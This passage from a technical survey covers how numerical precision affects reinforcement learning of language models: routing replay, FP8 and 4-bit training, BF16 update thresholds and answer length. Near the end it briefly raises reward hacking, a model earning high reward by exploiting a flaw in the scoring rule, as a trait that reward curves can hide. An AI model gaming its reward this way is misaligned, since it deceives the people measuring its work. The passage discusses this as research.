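Before the repairs, training collapsed around step 130. Afterward, the reward kept improving through all 150 updates. At the 400 token positions with the largest initial discrepancies, the average log-probability difference fell from 0.605 to 0.399. That probably overstates the improvement, because even a change that only reshuffled the rounding errors would have lowered the average somewhat at positions chosen for their large discrepancies.

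### Replaying the sampler's expert choices

Routing replay deals with the largest extra source of discrepancy in mixture-of-experts models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, record which experts the sampler selects for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes its own router scores $s_i$, which determine how much each selected expert contributes:

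$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if the sampler selected expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer uses two experts, and the trainer's three highest scores are 1.200, 0.501 and 0.500. On its own, the trainer would use the first two experts. If the sampler used the first and third, the trainer uses them too, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. These weights depend on the trainer's scores, so the gradient can still train the router.

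Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron on about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two programs' routers disagreed in about 10% of cases, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Replay cut the KL divergence from 0.0015 per token to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two also became about ten times rarer with replay.

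Replay removed almost 90% of the gap between these two models, although they also differ in other ways. Because replay changes only the choice of experts, this is stronger evidence that routing causes most of the additional discrepancy than the correlations Yu and colleagues found.

Switching to FP16 alone would probably leave many routing differences. Ma and colleagues found an average of about six per token. If FP16 made errors in the router scores eight times smaller, they should flip about one-eighth as many near-ties, which would still leave a difference in a large share of tokens.

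Replay also stabilized training. The table shows runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch. The score is each run's best average on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
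| | GRPO with both | 70.1 | None |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 69.2 | None |
| | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |
| | GRPO with both | 69.2 | None |

Adding importance weights to replay did not help, perhaps because little discrepancy was left to correct. On software engineering tasks, GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps without replay but remained stable with it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.8% without replay to 38.6% with it.

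Replay added 3.45% to the time per token and at most 2.5 GB of ordinary memory per machine. For agents that work over many turns, the sampler can store the expert choices with its KV cache, so it does not have to reprocess earlier turns. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as the most important mixture-of-experts-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. Its example is a model that uses a single expert per layer, where a different choice replaces the layer's entire expert output.

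*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this method from an older version that replays the trainer's own expert choices from before the update. The older version prevents weight updates from changing the experts while the trainer reuses a batch, but it does not reduce differences between the trainer and the sampler. It has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch.

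Recorded expert choices become outdated as training changes the router, so the trainer optimizes the model with experts that the router would no longer select. *PR2* (2026) bounds the resulting gradient error. It also trains predictors of how the router will change over the next few updates, so that the sampler can use the experts that the updated model is likely to choose.

### Low precision in one program or both

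The methods described so far try to reduce rounding errors in 16-bit training or make them match between the trainer and the sampler. Teams that want faster generation use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers in the sampler, which makes the errors larger. They can leave the trainer in BF16 and correct for the difference, or they can have the trainer make the same rounding errors as the sampler.

*FP8-RL* tests both approaches. On the dense Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-bit sampler with truncated importance sampling matched BF16 training, but accuracy was lower without the correction. In one run on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a BF16 trainer and an 8-bit sampler, the correction was not enough. The KL divergence between the trainer and sampler rose above 5 around step 700, and the run failed. A run that used 8-bit numbers in both stayed close to BF16 training. An earlier comparison on the same model, with a different trainer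 and smaller batches, had shown no problem with quantizing only the sampler.

In *Jet-RL*, Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that training with an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer matched the accuracy of full BF16 training when responses were shorter than about 4,000 tokens, but fell behind at 8,000 and collapsed after 20 steps at 16,000. Results also varied with the task and the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B trained as well as in BF16, but the version without instruction tuning soon fell behind. Xi and colleagues suggest that a confident model is less sensitive to small errors, which agrees with the factor $1-p$ in the formula for the mismatch ratio.

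These results are hard to reconcile with *FP8-RL*, where a dense model trained well on responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The importance weights may explain part of the difference, but even without them, that model lost accuracy rather than collapsing within 20 steps.

In Jet-RL, the trainer keeps its master weights in BF16, but its forward pass rounds every value to the same format and at the same point as the sampler does. QaRL does the same for formats as small as 4-bit weights. Its trainer performs the actual low-precision matrix products and sends the rounded weights directly to the sampler, so the sampler does not need to round them again.

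Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the model would learn nothing from an exact gradient through it. QaRL therefore uses the straight-through estimator, a standard technique that treats rounding in the backward pass as if it left each number unchanged.

| Source | Model | Low precision in the sampler only | Low precision in both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FP8-RL* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Failed around step 700 | Close to BF16 |
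| Xi and colleagues | Several models | Usually more than 5% below BF16 | About 1% below BF16 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Average mathematics score of 45.7 | 51.2, compared with 52.1 in BF16 |

Matching precision may account for only part of the improvement in QaRL, because Gu and colleagues also changed the loss. They had noticed that low-precision samplers sometimes produce repetitive or garbled text in long responses. Tokens in such text can have very large importance ratios, which PPO leaves unclipped when the advantage is negative. The new loss limits these ratios too and discards whole responses with extreme ratios.

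In *Unified FP8*, LMSYS, whose members develop SGLang, looked for the source of the 8-bit error by simulating 8-bit rounding of the inputs while doing the matrix products in BF16. The results were about 100 times further from those of ordinary BF16 than from those of real 8-bit products. Rounding the inputs therefore causes nearly all the error, so a better 8-bit kernel would hardly help.

LMSYS then added the simulated rounding to a BF16 trainer whose sampler used 8-bit numbers. Rounding in the forward pass alone reduced the mismatch about as much as switching the whole trainer to 8-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers in both the trainer and the sampler also reduced the mismatch for mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 235 billion parameters. When only the sampler used them, the mismatch grew with model size, in models of up to about 1 trillion parameters.

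But matching the sampler can create a new mismatch with the reference model. In the LMSYS experiments, the KL loss at the first step was much higher with 8-bit rounding in the trainer's forward pass than with BF16. LMSYS attributes this to quantization error, which would appear in the KL loss if the reference model still ran in BF16. Running the reference in the same 8-bit format would bring the initial KL close to zero, but the penalty would then pull the policy toward the quantized model. Similarly, if routing replay makes the policy use the sampler's experts while the reference chooses its own, their log-probabilities can differ before training begins.

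Some parts of the model need more precision than others. *FP8-RL* found that leaving the router in BF16 was enough to keep the mismatch low, and that using FP32 instead added little benefit. It also keeps the output layer out of the 8-bit format because quantizing that layer can noticeably degrade the generated text.

Gradients need a wider range than forward-pass values. When *FP8-RL* used E4M3 for both passes, training collapsed after about 500 steps. In some expert layers, a growing share of gradient values exceeded E4M3's range even after scaling. Training stayed stable with E5M2 in the backward pass. QaRL avoids the problem by keeping the backward pass in higher precision.

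In *FP8-RL*, 8-bit weights and inputs sped up generation by 10–20% for the dense model and 30–50% for the mixture-of-experts model. Also storing the dense model's KV cache in 8 bits raised its gain to 44%. Running the trainer in 8 bits to match does not necessarily make training faster. *FP8-RL* reports no significant speedup in the trainer, and LMSYS found that 8-bit training can be slower than BF16 when batches are small. Xi and colleagues report that the whole training process ran 16% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Gu and colleagues report a 30% gain for the 30-billion-parameter one.

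### What each method costs and leaves behind

The methods can be combined, since most of them address different sources of the discrepancy. None of them removes policy lag.

| Method | Source it removes or reduces | Cost | Numerical discrepancy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | Coarse rounding in BF16 | Loss scaling and a risk of overflow | Smaller rounding errors; some different expert choices |
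| FP32 output layer | Rounding of the logits | A slower output layer | Errors from all earlier layers |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Effect of batch size | 10–33% slower generation | Differences in code and in the number of GPUs |
| Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels in both programs | Order of addition | 22–63% slower generation | None in the dense models tested |
| Aligned rounding locations | Different rounding between selected operations | 1–2% more trainer computation for the RoPE path, 5–11% for all three places | Most of the measured KL divergence |
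| Layer-by-layer search | Software errors and mismatched formats | Engineering time | Order of addition |
| Routing replay | Different expert choices | About 3% more time and a few gigabytes of memory | About as much as in a dense model |
| Same low-precision format in both programs | Quantization error in only one program | Possible mismatch with the reference; gradients need a wider range | Differences in code and order of addition |

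## Whether precision changes what the model learns

Most comparisons of number formats measure accuracy or reward, but two models can match on both and still differ in answer length or refusal rate. Such differences can come from the format a model runs in as well as from training. Suppose a developer trains one model in BF16 and another in 4-bit numbers, runs each in its own format, and finds that the 4-bit model refuses more requests. Training may have produced different weights, or the weights may be much the same and running them in 4-bit may cause the extra refusals. To separate the two effects, the developer would have to run both models in the same format.

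### The same weights in another format

In the full results from Qi and colleagues for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average scores depend little on whether the model runs in a 16-bit or a 32-bit format.

| Competition and token limit | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, 8,000 tokens | 50.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| AMC 2023, 32,000 tokens | 62.4% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| AIME 2024, 8,000 tokens | 22.6% | 20.1% | 22.3% |
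| AIME 2024, 32,000 tokens | 29.9% | 30.9% | 28.4% |

No format is consistently best. With 32 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems, each score has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so chance could explain even the largest gap in the table, 2.5 points.

Individual answers vary far more than these averages. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same weights on 12 hardware setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In one test the model always chose the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have produced the same response on every setup. A second test used random sampling on six setups. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024.

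| Standard deviation across setups | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most probable token | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Length of a response, most probable token | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Accuracy, average of 64 sampled runs | 0.37 points | 0.54 points | 0.74 points |

The share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so rounding in BF16 had about the same effect as a new random seed. Averaging over many runs removed most of the variation, and BF16 then varied no more than FP32. A larger test set also reduces the variation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of the BF16 responses differed between setups at some point.

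*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* found a similar pattern when comparing BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, switching formats changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of school mathematics problems. On the programming test HumanEval, only 26.2% of the model's responses were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% of the programs either worked in both or failed in both.

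Near-ties can also affect whether a model refuses a prompt. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for prompts that a model refuses in one numerical format but answers in another with the same weights, and found some for every model tested. Such a search does not show how common these prompts are in ordinary use.

Lower-precision formats can shift a model's behavior in a consistent direction, which would not average out over many responses. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, rounding a model to 4 bits changed a preference it had acquired in training, though its text stayed fluent.

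### The deployment gap

Training under a numerical discrepancy can produce a different model. Li and colleagues measured policies many times further apart than the noise floor, and Yang and colleagues found that rounding in the loss alone moved a student away from an identical teacher. Qi and colleagues describe a further effect, a deployment gap that would remain even if training ran perfectly, because the best weights for the trainer's probabilities $p$ need not be the best for the sampler's probabilities $q$.

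Importance weights cannot remove this gap. Weighting each response by $p/q$ turns an average over the sampler's responses into an average over the trainer's. A perfect correction therefore finds the model parameters that are best for the trainer, even if a different program later runs the model. Qi and colleagues make this argument but do not measure the gap separately.

The KL-regularized objective gives an estimate of the size of the gap. Up to a constant, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. If training brings the trainer exactly to $\pi^*$, the sampler with the same weights falls short of the optimum by

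$$J(\pi^*)-J(q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Yang and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.0011 nats per token in BF16, which adds up to 1.1 nats over a 1,000-token response. With $\beta=0.04$, the shortfall in the regularized objective is 0.044, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. Part of this shortfall is a larger KL penalty rather than a lower reward. In FP16, the shortfall would be about 60 times smaller.

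A different bound applies to runs without a KL penalty. Suppose that the trainer's and the sampler's average rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every setting of the weights. Then, when the sampler computes the probabilities, the trainer's best weights earn an average reward at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the sampler's best weights. This holds because switching programs changes the average reward by at most $\epsilon$ in each direction, and no weights do better than the trainer's best ones when the trainer computes the probabilities. Qi and colleagues' scores suggest that $\epsilon$ is at most a few points between 16-bit and 32-bit formats. But they tested only one model, and training might reach weights for which the two programs differ more.

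The limitation applies to importance weighting, but methods that put the sampler's probabilities into the loss, such as Sampler Replay, can narrow the gap.

The gap is large enough to measure at 4 bits. *QATFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO in BF16 and in NVFP4, which stores 4-bit floating-point numbers with a shared 8-bit scale for every 16 values. It reports average scores over five mathematical reasoning benchmarks.

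| Format during training | Format during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 52.1% |
| BF16 | NVFP4 | 48.1% |
| NVFP4 | NVFP4 | 50.8% |

Rounding the BF16-trained model to NVFP4 lowered its score by 4.0 points, and training in NVFP4 recovered 2.7 of them. The drop comes from the format, since the first two rows have the same trained weights apart from this rounding, and the recovery comes from training, since the last two rows share a test format. Running the NVFP4-trained weights in BF16 would show whether they are good in general or only suited to 4-bit rounding. *QATFactory* used simple rounding to the nearest value, and a more careful method might have lowered the score less.

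### Quantizing after reinforcement learning

In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *QATFactory*. They trained four Qwen3 base models on 10,000 mathematics problems and either quantized them afterward or used quantized weights during training. The table shows the average reward on five mathematics benchmarks, where a correct answer in the right format earns 1.1.

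| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| GRPO without quantization | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| The same GRPO model, rounded to 4 bits | 0.223 | 0.369 | 0.527 | 0.581 |
| GRPO with an adapter on a 4-bit base | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| GRPO with 8-bit rounding in training | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |

Rounding to 4 bits after training preserved 89% of the improvement in the largest model but only 41% in the smallest. Training with 8-bit rounding did worse than rounding to 4 bits afterward in the three larger models, and it left the 4-billion-parameter model slightly below where it started.

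Rounding to 4 bits preserves much of what the model learned, even though fine-tuning changes most weights by less than the distance between neighboring 4-bit values. Suppose those values are 0.0067 apart and training raises every weight by 0.001. If the base weights are spread evenly between the values, training makes about 15% of them round to the next value up, which is 0.0067 higher. The average change is still 0.001, so the rounded model keeps the overall change but gains noise. If the base weights already lie on the 4-bit values, as in the merged adapters discussed earlier, rounding returns every weight to its original value and the change disappears.

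Kumar and colleagues attribute the poor results of 8-bit training to the sudden shock of quantization during reinforcement learning, but very small updates may also have contributed. The learning rate in that run was $10^{-6}$, so if neighboring 8-bit values are 0.002 apart, one step moves a weight by a two-thousandth of that distance. Most weights in the forward pass would then stay the same for a long time. The adapter runs used a learning rate 100 times as high and did not round the adapter's weights to 4 bits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantization. It also covers only mathematical reward and does not show whether rounding preserved or removed anything else the models had learned.

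### Updates too small for BF16

Small updates can have the same problem in BF16. A weight's BF16 copy changes once the FP32 master has moved half the spacing between neighboring BF16 numbers, at about the learning rate $\eta$ per step. Hugging Face approximates the spacing as $2^{-7}$ times the weight, which gives

$$K\approx\frac{|W|\cdot2^{-7}}{2\eta}=\frac{|W|}{256\,\eta}$$

steps. At $\eta=10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.1 needs 391 steps in the same direction.

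The approximation is exact only when the weight is a power of two, and for other weights it can be almost twice the true value. BF16 numbers near 0.1 are 0.00049 apart, so a weight of 0.1 needs to move by half that, 0.00024, which takes about 244 steps. In FP16 it takes about 31. Real updates often change direction, so it takes more steps in either format.

Without a master copy, each step starts from a BF16 number and rounds back to the same one, so a weight of 0.1 will not change however long training lasts. At $\eta=10^{-6}$, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 can change. This is why Hugging Face's run with BF16 weights failed at that learning rate.

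With a master copy, the updates are only delayed. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models from three families with GRPO at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the BF16 copies stayed the same, and more than 98% were still unchanged after eight steps. Because so few values change, a trainer can send the sampler only the new ones. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 100 while reproducing the trainer's BF16 weights exactly.

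The delay can slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap* (2026) found that BF16 training took more steps than FP16 training to reach the same reward, even when the trainer and sampler produced identical log-probabilities. A mismatch between trainer and sampler therefore cannot explain all of FP16's advantage. The paper attributes the remaining difference to weights that stay at the same BF16 value despite updates.

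Its remedy is stochastic rounding. If a master weight has moved a quarter of the way from one BF16 number to the next, it rounds up with probability one quarter, so the rounded weight is correct on average. With this change, BF16 training was as fast as FP16 training. A higher learning rate also sped up BF16 training, but it moved the policy further from its starting point.

This seems to conflict with *Draw Once*, where redrawing the random rounding each time hurt training badly. But that experiment used 8-bit weights, which have much larger rounding errors, and most of the damage came from the PPO clip.

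### Sparse weight changes

The BF16 threshold also affects the well-known claim that reinforcement learning trains only a small subnetwork of a large language model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this claim in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, based on a comparison of published models before and after fine-tuning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, including 81.4% in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

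Their test counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring BF16 numbers are closer together than that, so a weight could move to the next number and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that detects any change in the stored BF16 value. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, but it changed more than the earlier figures suggested.

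Two experiments suggest that the unchanged weights are largely an artifact of BF16. *RL's Razor* (2025) repeated its training in FP32 and got models that performed identically, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Their published examples also fit this explanation. Among models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, three had 45–54% of their weights unchanged, while two versions of a model known for its unusually long training had only 36–38%.

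Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation. The verl framework keeps its optimizer values in FP32, so small updates can add up, and a weight that stays unchanged must have received updates that added up to very little. They also found that different runs from the same checkpoint changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance.

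That baseline assumes every weight is equally likely to change. In BF16, small weights change first, and runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights. Some of the overlap would therefore occur even if the updates were not concentrated in any part of the model. Repeating the comparison among weights of similar size would show how much of the overlap remains after accounting for size.

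The hidden updates seem to matter little for final accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. Compared with full training, average accuracy rose slightly, from 40.3% to 41.9% for DPO and from 69.8% to 72.2% for a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME. Together with the FP32 result in *RL's Razor*, this suggests that lost or delayed updates mainly affect how quickly a model learns, as long as training runs long enough and the master weights are precise.

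### Quantization noise as exploration

*QeRL* (2025) claims that low precision can improve what a model learns. It trains 16-bit adapters on a frozen NVFP4 base. The rounding raises the policy's entropy by spreading probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. According to the paper, the model then tries a wider range of answers and finds better ones.

The system also adds random noise to the weights in later stages and gradually reduces it. The table compares training with and without this extra noise. The BigMath rows are averages over four mathematics benchmarks after training on BigMath.

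| Qwen2.5 model and training data | 16-bit adapter | NVFP4 base | NVFP4 base with added noise | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | 76.1% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.1% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| 7B, BigMath | 35.7% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| 14B, BigMath | 40.2% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| 32B, BigMath | 42.2% | 41.4% | 45.6% | 46.2% |

Quantization alone changed the score by −0.8 to +1.3 points, except for a large gain on the 3B model. On the 14B and 32B models, most of the improvement came from noise that *QeRL* added deliberately, which a 16-bit model could also use.

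Other 4-bit formats did not show the same benefit. On GSM8K, the 3B model reached 76.1% with NF4, the format used in QLoRA, and 73.4% with MXFP4, which uses one scale for every 32 values. Neither format beat the 16-bit adapter, and the 7B model scored lower with both than with 16 bits. If rounding noise in general helped exploration, these formats should have helped too.

The runs also used different learning rates, $10^{-5}$ for the 4-bit models and $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 16-bit adapter. *QeRL* explains that the 16-bit runs collapsed late in training at higher rates. At $5\times10^{-6}$, the NVFP4 model was only slightly better than the 16-bit model. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it stayed stable and learned almost twice as fast as the 16-bit model, which often collapsed. The main benefit may therefore be that the quantized model tolerates a higher learning rate. Raising the 16-bit model's sampling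 temperature until its entropy matched the 4-bit model's would test exploration more directly.

Later work has not confirmed the exploration effect. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) notes that *QeRL* found the effect incidentally while working on efficiency and did not analyze the noise systematically. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained adapters on a 32-billion-parameter model with an NF4 base and found no significant difference from BF16 on five benchmarks, but could not test NVFP4 on its hardware. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the adapter on a 4-bit base never beat ordinary GRPO, although the GRPO baseline trained all the weights.

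Quantization does not always keep entropy high. *TRACE* (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model on coding tasks with the weights and KV cache in NVFP4. With ordinary quantization-aware training, entropy fell sharply after about 100 steps.

Any benefit also seems to require the trainer and sampler to use the same rounded weights, as they do in *QeRL*. *QUADS* (2026) combined an NVFP4 sampler with a BF16 trainer and found that accuracy on mathematics and coding had dropped severely after 260 steps. Aligning the two restored accuracy to the level of BF16 training. In that setting, any exploration added by the sampler's noise did not make up for the harm caused by the numerical mismatch.

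### Answer length and other traits

The clearest reported difference in a healthy model is in answer length. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared GRPO with an NVFP4 trainer and with a BF16 trainer. Both reached a reward of about 0.95, but the NVFP4-trained models wrote answers of about 400 tokens, compared with about 500 for the BF16-trained models. The difference appeared with both a BF16 and an 8-bit sampler, so it is less likely to be the result of a single unlucky run.

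The paper suggests that quantization may encourage more efficient reasoning. The numerical discrepancy is another possible explanation, because the NVFP4 trainer differed from its sampler, while the BF16 trainer and sampler used the same format. Running several seeds per setting would show whether a 100-token difference is more than the usual variation between runs.

Answers also became shorter in *TRACE*, but there the shortening may have been an early sign of failure, because the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities was widening at the same time and entropy had already dropped. The *TRACE* method kept the gap small and the answers long. In the TRL experiment, the mismatched run's long answers showed only that it had hardly learned to write short ones.

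| Source | Formats compared | Difference | State of the lower-precision or mismatched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* | NVFP4 or BF16 trainer | About 400 instead of 500 tokens per answer | Same reward as BF16 |
| *QeRL* | NVFP4 or BF16 base with an adapter | Higher entropy | Stable, but with a higher learning rate |
| *TRACE* | NVFP4 training with or without the *TRACE* method | Lower entropy, then shorter answers | Growing gap between trainer and sampler |
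| Hugging Face | FP32 or BF16 trainer with a BF16 sampler | Answers stayed long | Did not learn the task |

Accuracy, reward, entropy and length do not measure how often a model refuses, tells users what they want to hear or makes false statements. Reward is an especially poor measure of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. If low precision made reward hacking more common, the training reward could rise. The results described earlier on refusals and acquired preferences came from running finished models in different formats, so they do not show what training in those formats would do.

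Precision could affect such traits in several ways without reducing accuracy. Drift and a quantized reference model could both shift the policy's preferences, and precision could also affect what the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much performance a model lost on other tests, including one of truthfulness and one of instruction following. If a numerical format makes the policy move further from the starting model to reach the same reward, the model may forget more.

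Testing this would require training the same model in two formats with several seeds each, stopping the runs at the same reward, and running all the finished models in one format. A difference in refusals or honesty would count as evidence of an effect only if it exceeded the variation between seeds. The test would also need many sampled responses per prompt, because a single response can change with the batch size.
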